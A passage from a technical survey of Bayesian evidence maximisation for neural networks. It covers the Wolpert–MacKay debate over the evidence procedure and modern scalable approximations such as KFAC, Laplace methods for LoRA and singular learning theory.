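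Wolpert also rejected the idea that using the evidence avoids the need to choose a prior. MacKay had written that a modern Bayesian uses the data to compare many priors. Wolpert replied that anyone who chooses a distribution for $\alpha$ has already chosen $P(w)$, before seeing any data. The evidence procedure replaces this fixed prior with a Gaussian whose width depends on the data. He proved that the two are equal only if $\alpha$ was known from the start, because a mixture of Gaussians of different widths is not a Gaussian.

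### When is the shortcut safe?

An approximation to the prior that is always wrong can still give a good posterior, if it is wrong only where the likelihood is small. Wolpert set out conditions that guarantee this. Write $h$ for the hyperparameters, $\hat h$ for the values the procedure selects and $\delta$ for the half-width of a narrow range around them. The conditions are:

1. $P(h\mid D)$ has a sharp peak at $\hat h$.
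2. The posterior over weights hardly changes across that peak: $|P(w\mid h,D)-P(w\mid\hat h,D)|<\tau$ for every $w$ and every $h$ within $\delta$ of $\hat h$.
3. Values of $h$ outside the peak contribute almost nothing: $\big|P(w\mid D)-\int_{\hat h-\delta}^{\hat h+\delta}P(w,h\mid D)\,dh\big|<\varepsilon$ for every $w$.

If these conditions hold, the approximate posterior density is within $\tau+\varepsilon$ of the exact one, apart from a constant factor. Wolpert complained that Gull had mentioned only the sharp peak, that MacKay had added only the slow variation, and that neither had calculated a bound on the error.

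The conditions also give a test of whether the approximation can be trusted at a given $w$. The factor $\alpha^{k/2}e^{-\alpha W/2}$ is largest at $\alpha=k/W(w)$, and if this value lies outside the peak of the evidence, the approximation cannot be trusted at that $w$. When the peak is narrow, the approximation can be right only for weight settings with nearly the same sum of squares.

Both the conditions and the test concern the density at each $w$. MacKay disagreed with Wolpert about the importance of this density. He wanted the probability of a new measurement or of a single weight, and no one needs the density at a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

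### A high peak with little probability

MacKay compared two ways of fitting a Gaussian to the posterior. The evidence framework chooses $\alpha$ first and fits the Gaussian at the best weights for that $\alpha$. The method he called MAP averages over $\alpha$ first, finds the peak of the resulting density and fits the Gaussian there. He based it on suggestions by Buntine and Weigend, since Wolpert had not explained how to get predictions from the exact density. A formula for the density at any $w$ is little help by itself, because a prediction requires an integral over all the weights.

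MacKay's objection to the MAP method is geometric. The probability in a region is density times volume, and in many dimensions almost none of the volume is near the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, 90% of the volume of a ball of radius 1 lies within 0.0023 of its surface. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has nearly all its probability in a thin shell of radius about 31.6, although its density is $10^{217}$ times higher at the centre than in the shell.

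Averaging over $\alpha$ mixes Gaussians of different widths, and the narrow ones contribute most of the density at the centre. If two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions differ in width by 1%, the narrower one is about 20,000 times as dense at the centre. The mixture can therefore have an enormous spike at $w=0$ that holds a negligible share of the probability. Wolpert had found this spike, and MacKay agreed that it was the maximum but argued that it was irrelevant.

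### Eight widgets in two boxes

MacKay illustrated the difference with a set of widgets, each with an unknown property $w_i$ called its "wibble". The wibbles come from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance $1/\alpha$, and each measurement adds noise with standard deviation 1. The prior on the standard deviation of the wibbles is flat in its logarithm from 0.1 to 10, so $\alpha$ lies between 0.01 and 100.

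Four measurements arrive: 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. For a given $\alpha$, the best estimate of each wibble is its measurement $d_i$ divided by $1+\alpha$. Each measured widget contributes $1/(1+\alpha)$ to $\gamma$, the effective number of parameters, and the evidence update $\alpha=\gamma/\sum w_i^2$ gives

$$\alpha=\frac{4}{\sum d_i^2-4}=\frac{4}{36.16-4}=0.124.$$

The peak of the averaged density satisfies nearly the same equation, with $k$ in place of $\gamma$. The solution is 0.145, so the two methods hardly differ.

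Now someone mentions that four more widgets are in a box next door and that nobody has measured them. This should not affect the estimates for the first four. An unmeasured widget adds nothing to $\gamma$, so the evidence answer stays the same. But $k$ doubles to 8, and the peak of the averaged density moves almost to zero:

| Widgets | Method | $\alpha$ | Estimates for the measured four | Error bar on each |
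|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 measured | Evidence | 0.124 | 2.8, −2.8, 2.5, −2.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 measured | MAP | 0.145 | 2.8, −2.8, 2.4, −2.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 measured, 4 not | Evidence | 0.124 | 2.8, −2.8, 2.5, −2.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 measured, 4 not | MAP | 79.2 | 0.040, −0.040, 0.035, −0.035 | 0.11 |

The MAP method estimates that a wibble measured at 3.2 is within about 0.1 of zero. But the four measurements are almost 100,000 times as probable at $\alpha=0.124$ as at $\alpha=79.2$, so the fitted Gaussian covers almost none of the posterior probability.

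The value 79.2 mostly reflects the upper limit of 100 on $\alpha$. With eight widgets and weights near zero, the effective $\alpha$ is about four fifths of the limit, so a limit of 1,000 would give about 800. With that higher limit, even the density for the original four widgets would have its highest peak near zero, as Wolpert's argument predicts. The eight-widget density also has a lower peak at $\alpha=0.49$, where the estimates are about ±2.1 and ±1.9. A program that starts from the measurements could stop there, which would distort the estimates much less. If the second box held six widgets instead of four, this lower peak would disappear too.

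Neural networks resemble the eight-widget case. Many weights have almost no effect on the training error, and weight decay holds them near zero. Removing these weights should not change the right amount of decay for the others, but under the MAP method the chosen amount can change drastically.

### Why $\gamma$ replaces $k$

The MAP method goes wrong because it treats an estimate of zero as if someone had observed a zero. For an unmeasured widget, the most probable wibble is 0, but its error bar at $\alpha=0.124$ is 2.8. To estimate the variance of the wibbles, one needs the expected square of each, which is the square of the estimate plus the square of its error bar. Averaged over the posterior at the selected $\alpha$, the sum of squares satisfies

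$$\sum_i w_i^2+\mathrm{Trace}(A^{-1})=\frac{k}{\alpha},$$

where the $w_i$ on the left are the estimates and the trace adds up their posterior variances. For the eight widgets, the squared estimates add up to 28.6 and the variances to 35.7. Dividing 8 by the total, 64.3, gives 0.124 again. Moving the trace to the other side gives $\alpha\sum w_i^2=k-\alpha\,\mathrm{Trace}(A^{-1})=\gamma$, which is the evidence update.

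MacKay compared $k$ and $\gamma$ to the two standard deviation keys on a calculator, which divide by $n$ and $n-1$. Dividing the sum of squares at the peak by $k$ underestimates the variance. Dividing by $\gamma$ corrects for the parameters that the data leave undetermined, much as dividing by $n-1$ corrects for estimating the mean from the same data. The correction is slight for a single fitted mean, but in a network $\gamma$ may be a small fraction of $k$.

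The same equation explains why Wolpert's test can fail when the predictions are sound. With 96 unmeasured widgets instead of four, $k/W(w)$ at the evidence estimates is 3.5, far outside the peak around 0.124. But samples from the posterior have much larger sums of squares than the estimates do, so at a typical sample $k/W(w)$ is close to 0.124 and the test succeeds. The approximation is therefore accurate where most of the probability lies, even though it gives the wrong density at its own peak.

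The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for models with unobserved quantities, instead sets $\alpha=k/\big(\sum w_i^2+\mathrm{Trace}(A^{-1})\big)$ at each round. Li, Mao and colleagues, in *On Hyper-Parameter Estimation in Empirical Bayes*, noted that MacKay's update had remained mainly a heuristic. They derived it by maximising a lower bound on the log evidence, alternating between the weights and $\alpha$. With a Gaussian posterior, EM and MacKay's update have the same optimum, and MacKay's usually reaches it faster. For the four widgets, starting from $\alpha=1$, MacKay's update reaches 0.135 in two rounds, while EM takes three to reach 0.136.

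### Point estimates and predictions

Wolpert was right about the point estimate. The exact MAP weights under a broad prior on $\alpha$ are at or near zero, and the evidence procedure does not find them. MacKay conceded that his approximation was not numerically close to the true posterior density and was never meant to be. Wolpert was also right about the prior. Researchers can use the evidence to choose among values of $\alpha$, but they must still assume a Gaussian prior on the weights and a distribution for $\alpha$. When the data determine many weights, the distribution for $\alpha$ has little influence on predictions, but the Gaussian assumption still matters.

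MacKay had the better argument about predictions. For models that are linear in their weights, he calculated how far the shortcut moves the mean and variance of a quantity $y=g\cdot w$, where $g$ is a fixed vector. If $\gamma$ is large, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt\gamma$ of the standard deviation of $y$ for nearly every $g$. The exception is when $g$ points in the direction in which the estimated weights move as $\alpha$ changes. The shortcut then makes the error bar too small, and MacKay gave a correction that adds the variance due to uncertainty in $\log\alpha$. He expected a similar result for networks but did not prove one.

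He drew a parallel with physics, in which $\alpha$ corresponds to the energy of a system and the individual weight settings to its states. When a system is in contact with a heat bath, its energy fluctuates, and its single most probable state is always the one with the lowest energy. An isolated system has a fixed energy, so it may have no chance of being in that state. For a large system, the two descriptions still predict the same pressure, because the energy hardly varies in either.

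Wolpert and Strauss (1996), in *What Bayes Has to Say About the Evidence Procedure*, accepted much of this, including that the procedure can be excellent for averages of low-dimensional quantities, such as the expected value of one weight, even though it gets the full posterior wrong. They also revised the 1992 sufficient conditions to refer to the average of whatever quantity the user wants, and a sharp peak in the evidence proved neither necessary nor sufficient.

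They still had two reservations about predictions. The joint distribution of a whole new data set has many dimensions, so they expected the procedure to do as badly there as on the posterior. The Gaussian it produces also has thinner tails than the true posterior, which matters when the user cares about rare events. Their example was a battleship captain who has little interest in the typical reconstruction of a radar image but wants to know the probability that it shows a periscope. For a routine forecast with an error bar, neither reservation matters much.

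MacKay (1999) argued in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* that the evidence framework adds negligible error to predictions under straightforward conditions. His general advice was to integrate over as many variables as possible and maximise over the rest. A network has far more weights than hyperparameters, so if only one group can be integrated out, it should be the weights.

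### When optimising fails

Optimising $\alpha$ is straightforward when $\gamma$ is large and the data do not clash badly with the model. MacKay thought $\gamma\approx3$ was often enough, because it fixes $\alpha$ to within a factor of $e$ and predictions seldom change much over that range. A serious clash can give the evidence two peaks, which a single value of $\alpha$ cannot represent.

With weak data, the evidence may have no peak. If the four widgets had given measurements of ±0.9, the sum of squares would be 3.24, and the formula $4/(\sum d_i^2-4)$ would give a negative $\alpha$. The evidence would keep rising as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, and maximising it would set every wibble to exactly zero, with no uncertainty. When the wibbles really vary as much as the noise does, four measurements have a sum of squares below 4 about 26% of the time. With forty widgets, the same failure occurs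 about 0.3% of the time.

Having many hyperparameters causes the opposite problem, overfitting. Wolpert and Strauss warned that sufficiently flexible hyperparameters let the prior concentrate on the weights that fit best. If each widget had its own prior mean and variance, the evidence would be highest with each mean equal to that widget's measurement and each variance zero. The resulting estimates would reproduce the noise exactly, with no reported uncertainty. MacKay's networks can't overfit to this extent because they have one decay constant for each group of weights and every prior mean is fixed at zero.

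Later papers report similar difficulties. *Probabilistic Zeeman-Doppler imaging of stellar magnetic fields* (2025) reconstructs the magnetic field of the star tau Scorpii from its light. Choosing a hyperparameter by maximising the evidence gave a field that contradicted the model's physical assumptions, and the evidence was sensitive to small changes in the hyperparameter. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) warns that in some models optimising and averaging can disagree no matter how much data there is, and that the difference can matter in high dimensions.

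A small $\gamma$ does not justify returning to the MAP method. MacKay advised keeping $\alpha$ as an explicit variable and integrating over it last. With a single $\alpha$, this is easily done by computing the prediction at a range of values and averaging the results, weighted by the evidence and the prior on $\alpha$. With dozens of hyperparameters, a grid of values becomes far too large.

### Drawing hyperparameters at random

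Neal avoided the choice by sampling the hyperparameters along with the weights. In the method of Neal's thesis, a program alternates between two steps. With the hyperparameters held fixed, hybrid Monte Carlo (now called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) moves the weights to a new setting. With the weights held fixed, the program draws new hyperparameters from their distribution given those weights. For a single $\alpha$ with a prior flat in $\log\alpha$ between two limits, that distribution is

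$$P(\alpha\mid w)\propto\alpha^{k/2-1}e^{-\alpha W(w)/2}$$

within the limits. It contains $k$ and not $\gamma$, because the current weights are a sample from the posterior and already have the sum of squares that a sample should have. Each pair of weights and hyperparameters gives a prediction, and the average over many pairs approximates the full Bayesian answer. The method needs no Gaussian fit and no sharp peak in the evidence. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, reported that it found appropriate scales for the weights automatically on a test problem.

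Sampling does not remove the need for a sensible prior on $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the evidence levels off at the small but positive probability that a network with all its weights at zero assigns to the data. If the prior is flat in $\log\alpha$ with no upper bound, the total probability at large $\alpha$ is therefore infinite, and in the limit a correct sampler would spend all its time there. Wolpert and Strauss pointed out that a very high upper bound expresses a strong belief that the weights are close to zero, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance about $\alpha$.

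Whether to optimise or average also depends on whether the prior has a known normalising constant. A Gaussian prior does, which makes $\alpha$ easy to draw. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) uses a more elaborate prior, designed to make a network behave like a chosen Gaussian process (a distribution over functions). Its normalising constant depends on the hyperparameters but has no simple formula, and the paper considers direct averaging unlikely to be tractable. It suggests maximising the evidence instead, using samples from the prior and the posterior to estimate the gradient, and mentions nested sampling as a possible way to do full averaging.

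Statisticians call the optimising approach empirical Bayes. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends it as a sensible way to choose a prior when expert knowledge is no guide, as with the weights of a network. It also argues that people who train several networks from different random starts and average their predictions are already learning a prior from the data, without computing the evidence.

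## Can the evidence be computed for large networks?

Computing the determinant of the curvature matrix was easy for MacKay's few hundred weights, but it takes on the order of $k^3$ operations for $k$ weights. A network with a million weights, small by current standards, would need a matrix of a trillion entries, which takes about four terabytes in single precision, and on the order of $10^{18}$ operations each time the matrix changed. The other terms of the log evidence take little more computation than the training error. Researchers working on larger networks have therefore mostly looked for substitutes for the determinant that are easier to compute.

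### Cheaper curvature

Most substitutes start from the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. For squared error and a single output, the exact curvature of $\beta E_D$ is

$$\beta\sum_n g_n g_n^{\mathsf T}+\beta\sum_n\big(y(x_n,w)-t_n\big)\,\nabla^2 y(x_n,w),$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first sum. It leaves out the curvature of the network function itself, as if the outputs were linear in the weights near their trained values. The loss is small when the residuals are small, or when they behave like noise unrelated to that curvature. In return, the matrix needs only first derivatives and never has negative eigenvalues. The exact matrix can have them, and then the Gaussian approximation breaks down.

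This matrix is still $k$ by $k$. For small data sets, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, used an identity for determinants to replace it with a smaller matrix that has one row for each combination of training example and output. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, the smaller matrix would have 500,000 rows.

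Kronecker factoring, or KFAC, makes a much larger saving. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights. For one training example, the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is a Kronecker product: every entry of one matrix multiplies a full copy of another. Both matrices are only 1,000 by 1,000. One comes from the layer's inputs and the other from derivatives with respect to its outputs. A sum of such products over many examples is no longer a Kronecker product, so KFAC adds up each factor separately and multiplies the totals, with a correction for the number of examples. If the two factors have eigenvalues $r_i$ and $s_j$, and the layer's prior precision is $\alpha$, the determinant of the block is

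$$\prod_{i,j}\,(r_i s_j+\alpha).$$

The program stores two million numbers instead of a trillion, and computing the eigenvalues takes a few billion operations. KFAC ignores all interaction between layers and, within a layer, any tendency for large inputs to go with large derivatives. If one example has factors 1 and 1 and another has factors 3 and 3, the true sum is $1\times1+3\times3=10$, but KFAC gives $(1+3)(1+3)/2=8$.

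The version that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal and ignores every correlation between weights. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ has determinant 3, while the product of its diagonal entries is 4. The diagonal product is never smaller than the determinant, so this version underestimates the evidence. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that keeping only diagonal blocks also underestimates it, however the matrix is divided, and that finer divisions give lower values. KFAC approximates its blocks further, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the Gauss-Newton approximation, not on the true evidence, and a lower bound can peak at a different hyperparameter value from the quantity it bounds. In a test on 1,000 handwritten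 digits, the diagonal version chose a clearly different prior precision from the full matrix, while the block versions did not.

Another way to shrink the matrix is to treat only some weights as uncertain. The last-layer version freezes all weights before the output weights, which makes the model linear in the remaining weights. The subnetwork version treats a chosen subset of weights from the whole network as uncertain. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) studies the subnetwork version for regression with Gaussian noise. Both versions leave out the posterior uncertainty of the frozen weights. This omission is serious for model comparison because the frozen weights were also fitted to the data, but the Occam factor includes no penalty for them.

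### Estimating the determinant from samples

Ordinary training can use small batches of examples because the training error is a sum over examples. The log-determinant is not such a sum, so each hyperparameter update requires a full pass through the data. Immer and colleagues took the matrix that has a row for each pair of example and output, divided its rows into batches, and ignored the entries that link different batches. This again gives a lower bound, but one that is a sum over batches, so a random batch provides an unbiased estimate. On the same 1,000 digits, batches with about 2% of the rows were enough to select good hyperparameters. Across all their experiments, the batch estimates made hyperparameter optimisation up to 25 times faster.

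Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates $\log\det A$ without forming the matrix $A$. It uses the identity $\log\det A=\mathrm{Trace}(\log A)$, and estimates the trace by averaging $z^{\mathsf T}(\log A)z$ over vectors $z$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. For the two-by-two matrix above, the vector $(1,1)$ gives 2.197 and $(1,-1)$ gives 0, so the average is $\log 3\approx 1.099$. The Lanczos algorithm approximates each $z^{\mathsf T}(\log A)z$ from products of $A$ with vectors, which a program can compute without storing $A$.

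This method uses the whole matrix, but its estimate is noisy. According to *A Range-Deflated Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature Method for Large-Scale Log-Determinant Estimation* (2026), reaching a relative error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random vectors. The method proposed in that paper handles a randomly chosen subspace separately and samples only the remainder. Even a small relative error can matter, because model comparison depends on absolute differences in log evidence. An error of 1% in a log-determinant of a million changes the log evidence by 5,000. Optimising hyperparameters also requires the slope of the estimate, which is the subject of *Fast and Stable Gradient Approximation for Quadratic Forms of Hermitian Matrix Functions* (2026). That paper lists Gauss-Newton matrices among the uses but tests log-determinants on a Gaussian process.

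### Setting the hyperparameters during training

MacKay's alternation between full training runs and hyperparameter updates would take too long for a deep network. The 2021 method of Immer and colleagues does both at once:

1. Initialise the weights as usual, and set the prior precision of every layer to 1.
2. Train for one epoch (one pass through the data) to reduce $M(w)$ with the current precisions.
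3. Every few epochs, make an extra pass to compute the approximate curvature, and find its eigenvalues.
4. Take many gradient steps that raise the log evidence with respect to the precisions. Only $\alpha$ changes in the determinant formula, so these steps reuse the eigenvalues and cost little.
5. Go back to step 2. At the end of training, compare the evidence of different architectures or of saved copies of the network.

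In the image experiments, steps 3 and 4 were run every ten epochs, with 100 gradient steps each time. Training this way with KFAC took about twice as long as one ordinary training run, and cross-validation could try two settings in that time. Each layer had one precision for its weights and another for its biases, and a residual network (ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections between layers) had around 400 hyperparameters.

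The Laplace approximation applies only at a minimum of $M$, and the weights are not at one during training. If $g$ is now the gradient of $M$, the quadratic approximation adds a term $\tfrac12g^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}g$ to the log evidence. Immer and colleagues tried including this term and got worse results. They suspected that it moves the centre of the Gaussian too far, by a full step of Newton's method, which often diverges on functions that are not quadratic. They left it out, so the quantity that the method maximizes during training is a heuristic until the weights converge.

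| Network and data | Cross-validation or published settings | Evidence, KFAC | Evidence, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 88.1% | 89.8% | 85.7% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 85.8% |

These are test accuracies without data augmentation. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The diagonal version did well on convolutional networks but did worse than cross-validation on the fully connected one. Part of the improvement may come from having a separate precision for each layer. The method matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian networks on six of eight small regression problems. It failed badly on a yacht data set, where the full Gauss-Newton matrix gave a mean negative log likelihood of 5.89, against 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation.

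Small changes to the determinant can reduce accuracy. Programs that use KFAC for other purposes often add the square root of the prior precision to each factor, a shortcut called damping. The product of the factors then contains unwanted cross-terms as well as the correct prior term. With damping, the convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 80.5% to 76.4%.

### Learning data augmentation

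People often train image classifiers on randomly shifted or rotated copies of each picture, and choose the range of shifts and rotations by trial and error. This augmentation does not fit easily into Bayes' rule. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) points out that treating $K$ copies of one picture as separate examples raises that picture's likelihood to the power $K$, as if there were $K$ times as much data.

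Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, made the transformations part of the network instead. Their network averages its output over random transformations of the input, so each picture still contributes one factor to the likelihood. Six hyperparameters $\eta$ set the ranges of horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical scaling, and shear. We can't choose them by minimising the training error, because forcing a flexible network to ignore rotation never improves its fit. The evidence can be higher with the restriction, because a model that puts less prior probability on functions the data rule out has a better Occam factor.

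Learning $\eta$ is harder than learning a prior precision, because every change in $\eta$ changes the curvature matrix itself. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}\log\det A=\mathrm{Trace}\Big(A^{-1}\frac{\partial A}{\partial\eta}\Big).$$

Differentiating the whole calculation automatically would take terabytes of memory for a deep network. Instead, the program sums $A$ over the data and inverts it, then makes a second pass over the data to accumulate the derivative batch by batch. In practice, both passes use a version of KFAC adapted to averaged outputs. The running time grows in proportion to the number of transformations sampled per picture.

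On digits rotated, shifted or rescaled by known amounts, the method recovered the type and range of each transformation. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a wide ResNet from 85.2% to 92.0%. Augerino, which instead adds a reward for wider ranges to the training objective, reached 87.7%. On some rescaled versions of CIFAR-10, the method learned invariance to shifts rather than to changes of scale, so the learned settings do not always identify the transformation behind the data. Immer and colleagues report that an earlier method by Schwöbel and colleagues, which computed the evidence only for the last layer, worked on small networks but failed on more complex data.

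### How large the networks have become

By 2021, the diagonal version had been applied to ResNets up to 110 layers deep on CIFAR images. More recent methods handle larger networks but rely less on the evidence. *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) applies one such method to ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, on ImageNet. The method lets the weights vary only along a limited number of directions. It chooses its prior by maximising the evidence, using curvature from 5,000 examples, and then sets the width of the posterior on validation data.

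For language models, the evidence usually covers only the weights added in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps an original weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that even the curvature matrix for these added weights is too large to compute. The first Laplace method for LoRA had to use KFAC and then compress the Kronecker factors again.

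Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, avoid the determinant entirely. Before fine-tuning, they compute the residuals $e_n$ of the pretrained model on the new data and the gradients $g_n$ of its outputs. If one random change to the weights generated all the new labels, the residuals of two examples should be correlated in proportion to the overlap of their gradients. Fitting that proportion by least squares gives the variance of the change:

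$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}e_ne_m\,(g_n\cdot g_m)}{\sum_{n\neq m}(g_n\cdot g_m)^2}.$$

A simple formula converts $\hat\theta$ into a prior precision for thin matrices of any rank, without validation data. On RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million weights, this prior gave better calibration and likelihood on new data than the one chosen by approximate evidence. This result counts against evidence maximisation as currently practised on such models, but the cause could be a weakness of the evidence itself or errors in approximating it.

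Software has made the smaller-scale methods routine. The package laplace-torch offers them for the neural-network library PyTorch, and *laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) is a counterpart for the library JAX. A laplax user supplies a trained network and chooses full, diagonal or low-rank curvature. The low-rank option keeps only the largest eigenvalues and so omits the directions that the data determine weakly. At its release, laplax had no Kronecker factors of its own. It can set the prior precision by maximising the evidence or by optimising a measure of prediction quality. Weber and colleagues note that optimising prediction quality often gives better predictions, while maximising the evidence takes less computation because it requires no matrix inverse.

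### One function, many values of the evidence

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change. The network's function stays the same, but the sum of squared weights and the curvature change, so the approximate evidence changes too. The exact evidence avoids this problem because it averages over all weight settings.

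Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, demonstrate this with two positive weights, $y=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$, and positive inputs. Let $\kappa=\beta\sum_nx_n^2$ and $q=u^2+v^2$. The Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues $\kappa q$ and 0, so up to a constant the log evidence is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{\alpha}{\kappa q+\alpha}-\tfrac12\alpha q.$$

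Setting its derivative to zero gives $\alpha^2+\kappa q\alpha-\kappa=0$. With $\kappa=1$ and both weights equal to 1, $q=2$ and the chosen precision is $\sqrt2-1=0.414$. Rescaling by 2 changes the weights to 2 and ½, so $q=4.25$ and the chosen precision drops to 0.224. The approximate evidence falls by about half, though the network computes the same function. The diagonal approximation adds to the error, since at the original weights it would choose 0.618 instead of 0.414.

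Their remedy is to rescale every network to a standard form before computing the evidence. For each hidden unit, let $s$ be the length of the vector of incoming weights and bias, and $t$ the length of the vector of outgoing weights. The standard form satisfies $s^{1-b}=t^{b}$ for a fixed $b$ between 0 and 1. The two lengths are equal at $b=\tfrac12$, and one of them is 1 at $b=0$ or $b=1$. A program multiplies each unit's incoming weights and bias by $t^b/s^{1-b}$, divides the outgoing weights by the same factor, and sweeps through the network until nothing changes. With $b=\tfrac12$, the weights 2 and ½ return to 1 and 1, and the precision to 0.414. One can also use the evidence to choose $b$, since each value amounts to a different prior.

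To test the remedy, Pal and Rai trained one network on Fashion-MNIST and made 20 randomly rescaled copies that gave the same outputs. They then fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to each.

| Across the 20 copies | Standard evidence | Standard form first |
|---|---|---|
| Largest chosen precision divided by the smallest | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Range of log evidence | 34,700 | below 0.02 |
| Largest difference in a predicted probability | 0.26 | about 0.000001 |

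Rescaling could also reverse a comparison of models. On CIFAR-10, a network in standard form with layers of 64 units had a log evidence 12,400 higher than one with layers of 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the wider network mildly and the narrower one strongly, the standard evidence was higher for the wider network in all 400 comparisons.

These random rescalings change the chosen precision more than ordinary retraining does. For the Fashion-MNIST network, the log of the precision had a standard deviation of 0.016 across training runs, compared with 0.356 across rescalings. Weight decay also pushes a network towards balance, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest at the balanced setting among all those that give the same function. ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 were already close to the standard form, and the remedy hardly changed their predictions. It did help convolutional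 networks on CIFAR-10, where it cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.13. The method does not apply to networks with normalisation layers, except to their last layer. Pal and Rai also have no general proof that the sweeps converge.

### When the curvature vanishes

The two-weight model has a zero eigenvalue because only the product $uv$ affects the fit. Large networks have many such directions, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory holds that the usual account of the evidence fails for them. In a regular model, every curvature grows in proportion to the number of examples $N$, so the posterior narrows as $1/\sqrt N$ in each of $k$ directions. The log evidence is then the best log likelihood minus $\tfrac k2\log N$, plus terms that stop growing. Watanabe showed that for singular models the formula becomes

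$$\log P(D)\approx\log P(D\mid w_0)-\ell\log N+(m-1)\log\log N,$$

where $w_0$ is the best setting of the weights. The learning coefficient $\ell$ is at most $k/2$ under the usual conditions on the prior, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. To find $\ell$, consider the share of the prior whose expected error is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this share falls as $\varepsilon^\ell$, apart from logarithmic factors. A broad valley of good settings gives a small $\ell$.

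For the two-weight model with $uv=1$, the good settings form a smooth curve. The data determine only one of the two directions, so $\ell=\tfrac12$ instead of 1. The Laplace approximation gets this growth rate right because a direction with no curvature adds no Occam penalty.

It fails where valleys cross. Take $y=uvx$ without the ReLU, with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, noise of variance 1, inputs whose mean square is 1, and data whose best-fitting slope is exactly zero. Any setting with $u=0$ or $v=0$ fits perfectly, so the good settings form a cross. The MAP estimate is at its centre, where the curvature of the error is zero in every direction. The Laplace approximation therefore applies no penalty at all. Here $\ell=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$, and the evidence can be integrated exactly:

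| Examples $N$ | Exact evidence ÷ best likelihood | $N^{-k/2}$, the regular rule | Laplace at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0061 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Exact learning coefficients are known only for fairly simple models, so for deep networks people estimate a local one by sampling. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, the program takes gradient steps on small batches, adds random noise to each step, and uses a weak pull towards $w^*$ to stay in the neighbourhood. If $E$ is the total negative log likelihood, the steps are meant to sample from a density proportional to $\exp(-E/\log N)$ times the effect of the pull. The estimate is

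$$\hat\ell=\frac{\langle E\rangle-E(w^*)}{\log N},$$

where $\langle E\rangle$ is the average over the samples. Each direction that the data determine raises $\langle E\rangle$ by $\tfrac12\log N$ and so adds ½ to the estimate, as it should. This needs only gradients, so it scales to networks far too large for a determinant, but the answer depends on the step size and the strength of the pull. Watanabe's criterion WBIC takes the same average over the whole posterior to approximate the log evidence itself. Pal and Rai also mention sBIC, another criterion designed for singular models.

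None of this gives a new way to set weight decay. The learning coefficient is the same for every smooth prior that gives positive density to the best weights, so it doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The prior precision affects only terms that stay bounded as $N$ grows, which the asymptotic formula leaves out.

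## Do networks with higher evidence generalise better?

The evidence is the probability of the training data under a model's prior. People who choose a network by its evidence usually want low error on new data. MacKay expected networks with higher evidence to have lower error on new data, and in 1992 he tested this on about 100 small networks.

### The robot-arm experiment

The task was the robot-arm problem that Neal also used. The true relation between the joint angles $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the position of the hand is

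$$y_1=2\cos x_1+1.3\cos(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=2\sin x_1+1.3\sin(x_1+x_2).$$

In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay generated 200 training pairs and 200 test pairs, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each coordinate. The networks differed in their random starting weights and number of hidden units. A network with $H$ hidden units has $5H+2$ weights, so one with 10 hidden units has 52 weights and one with 20 has 102. MacKay used the Laplace approximation to compute each network's evidence from the training pairs alone.

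The evidence was highest for networks with 10 to 12 hidden units. Larger networks could fit the training pairs more closely, but the better fit no longer made up for their smaller Occam factors.

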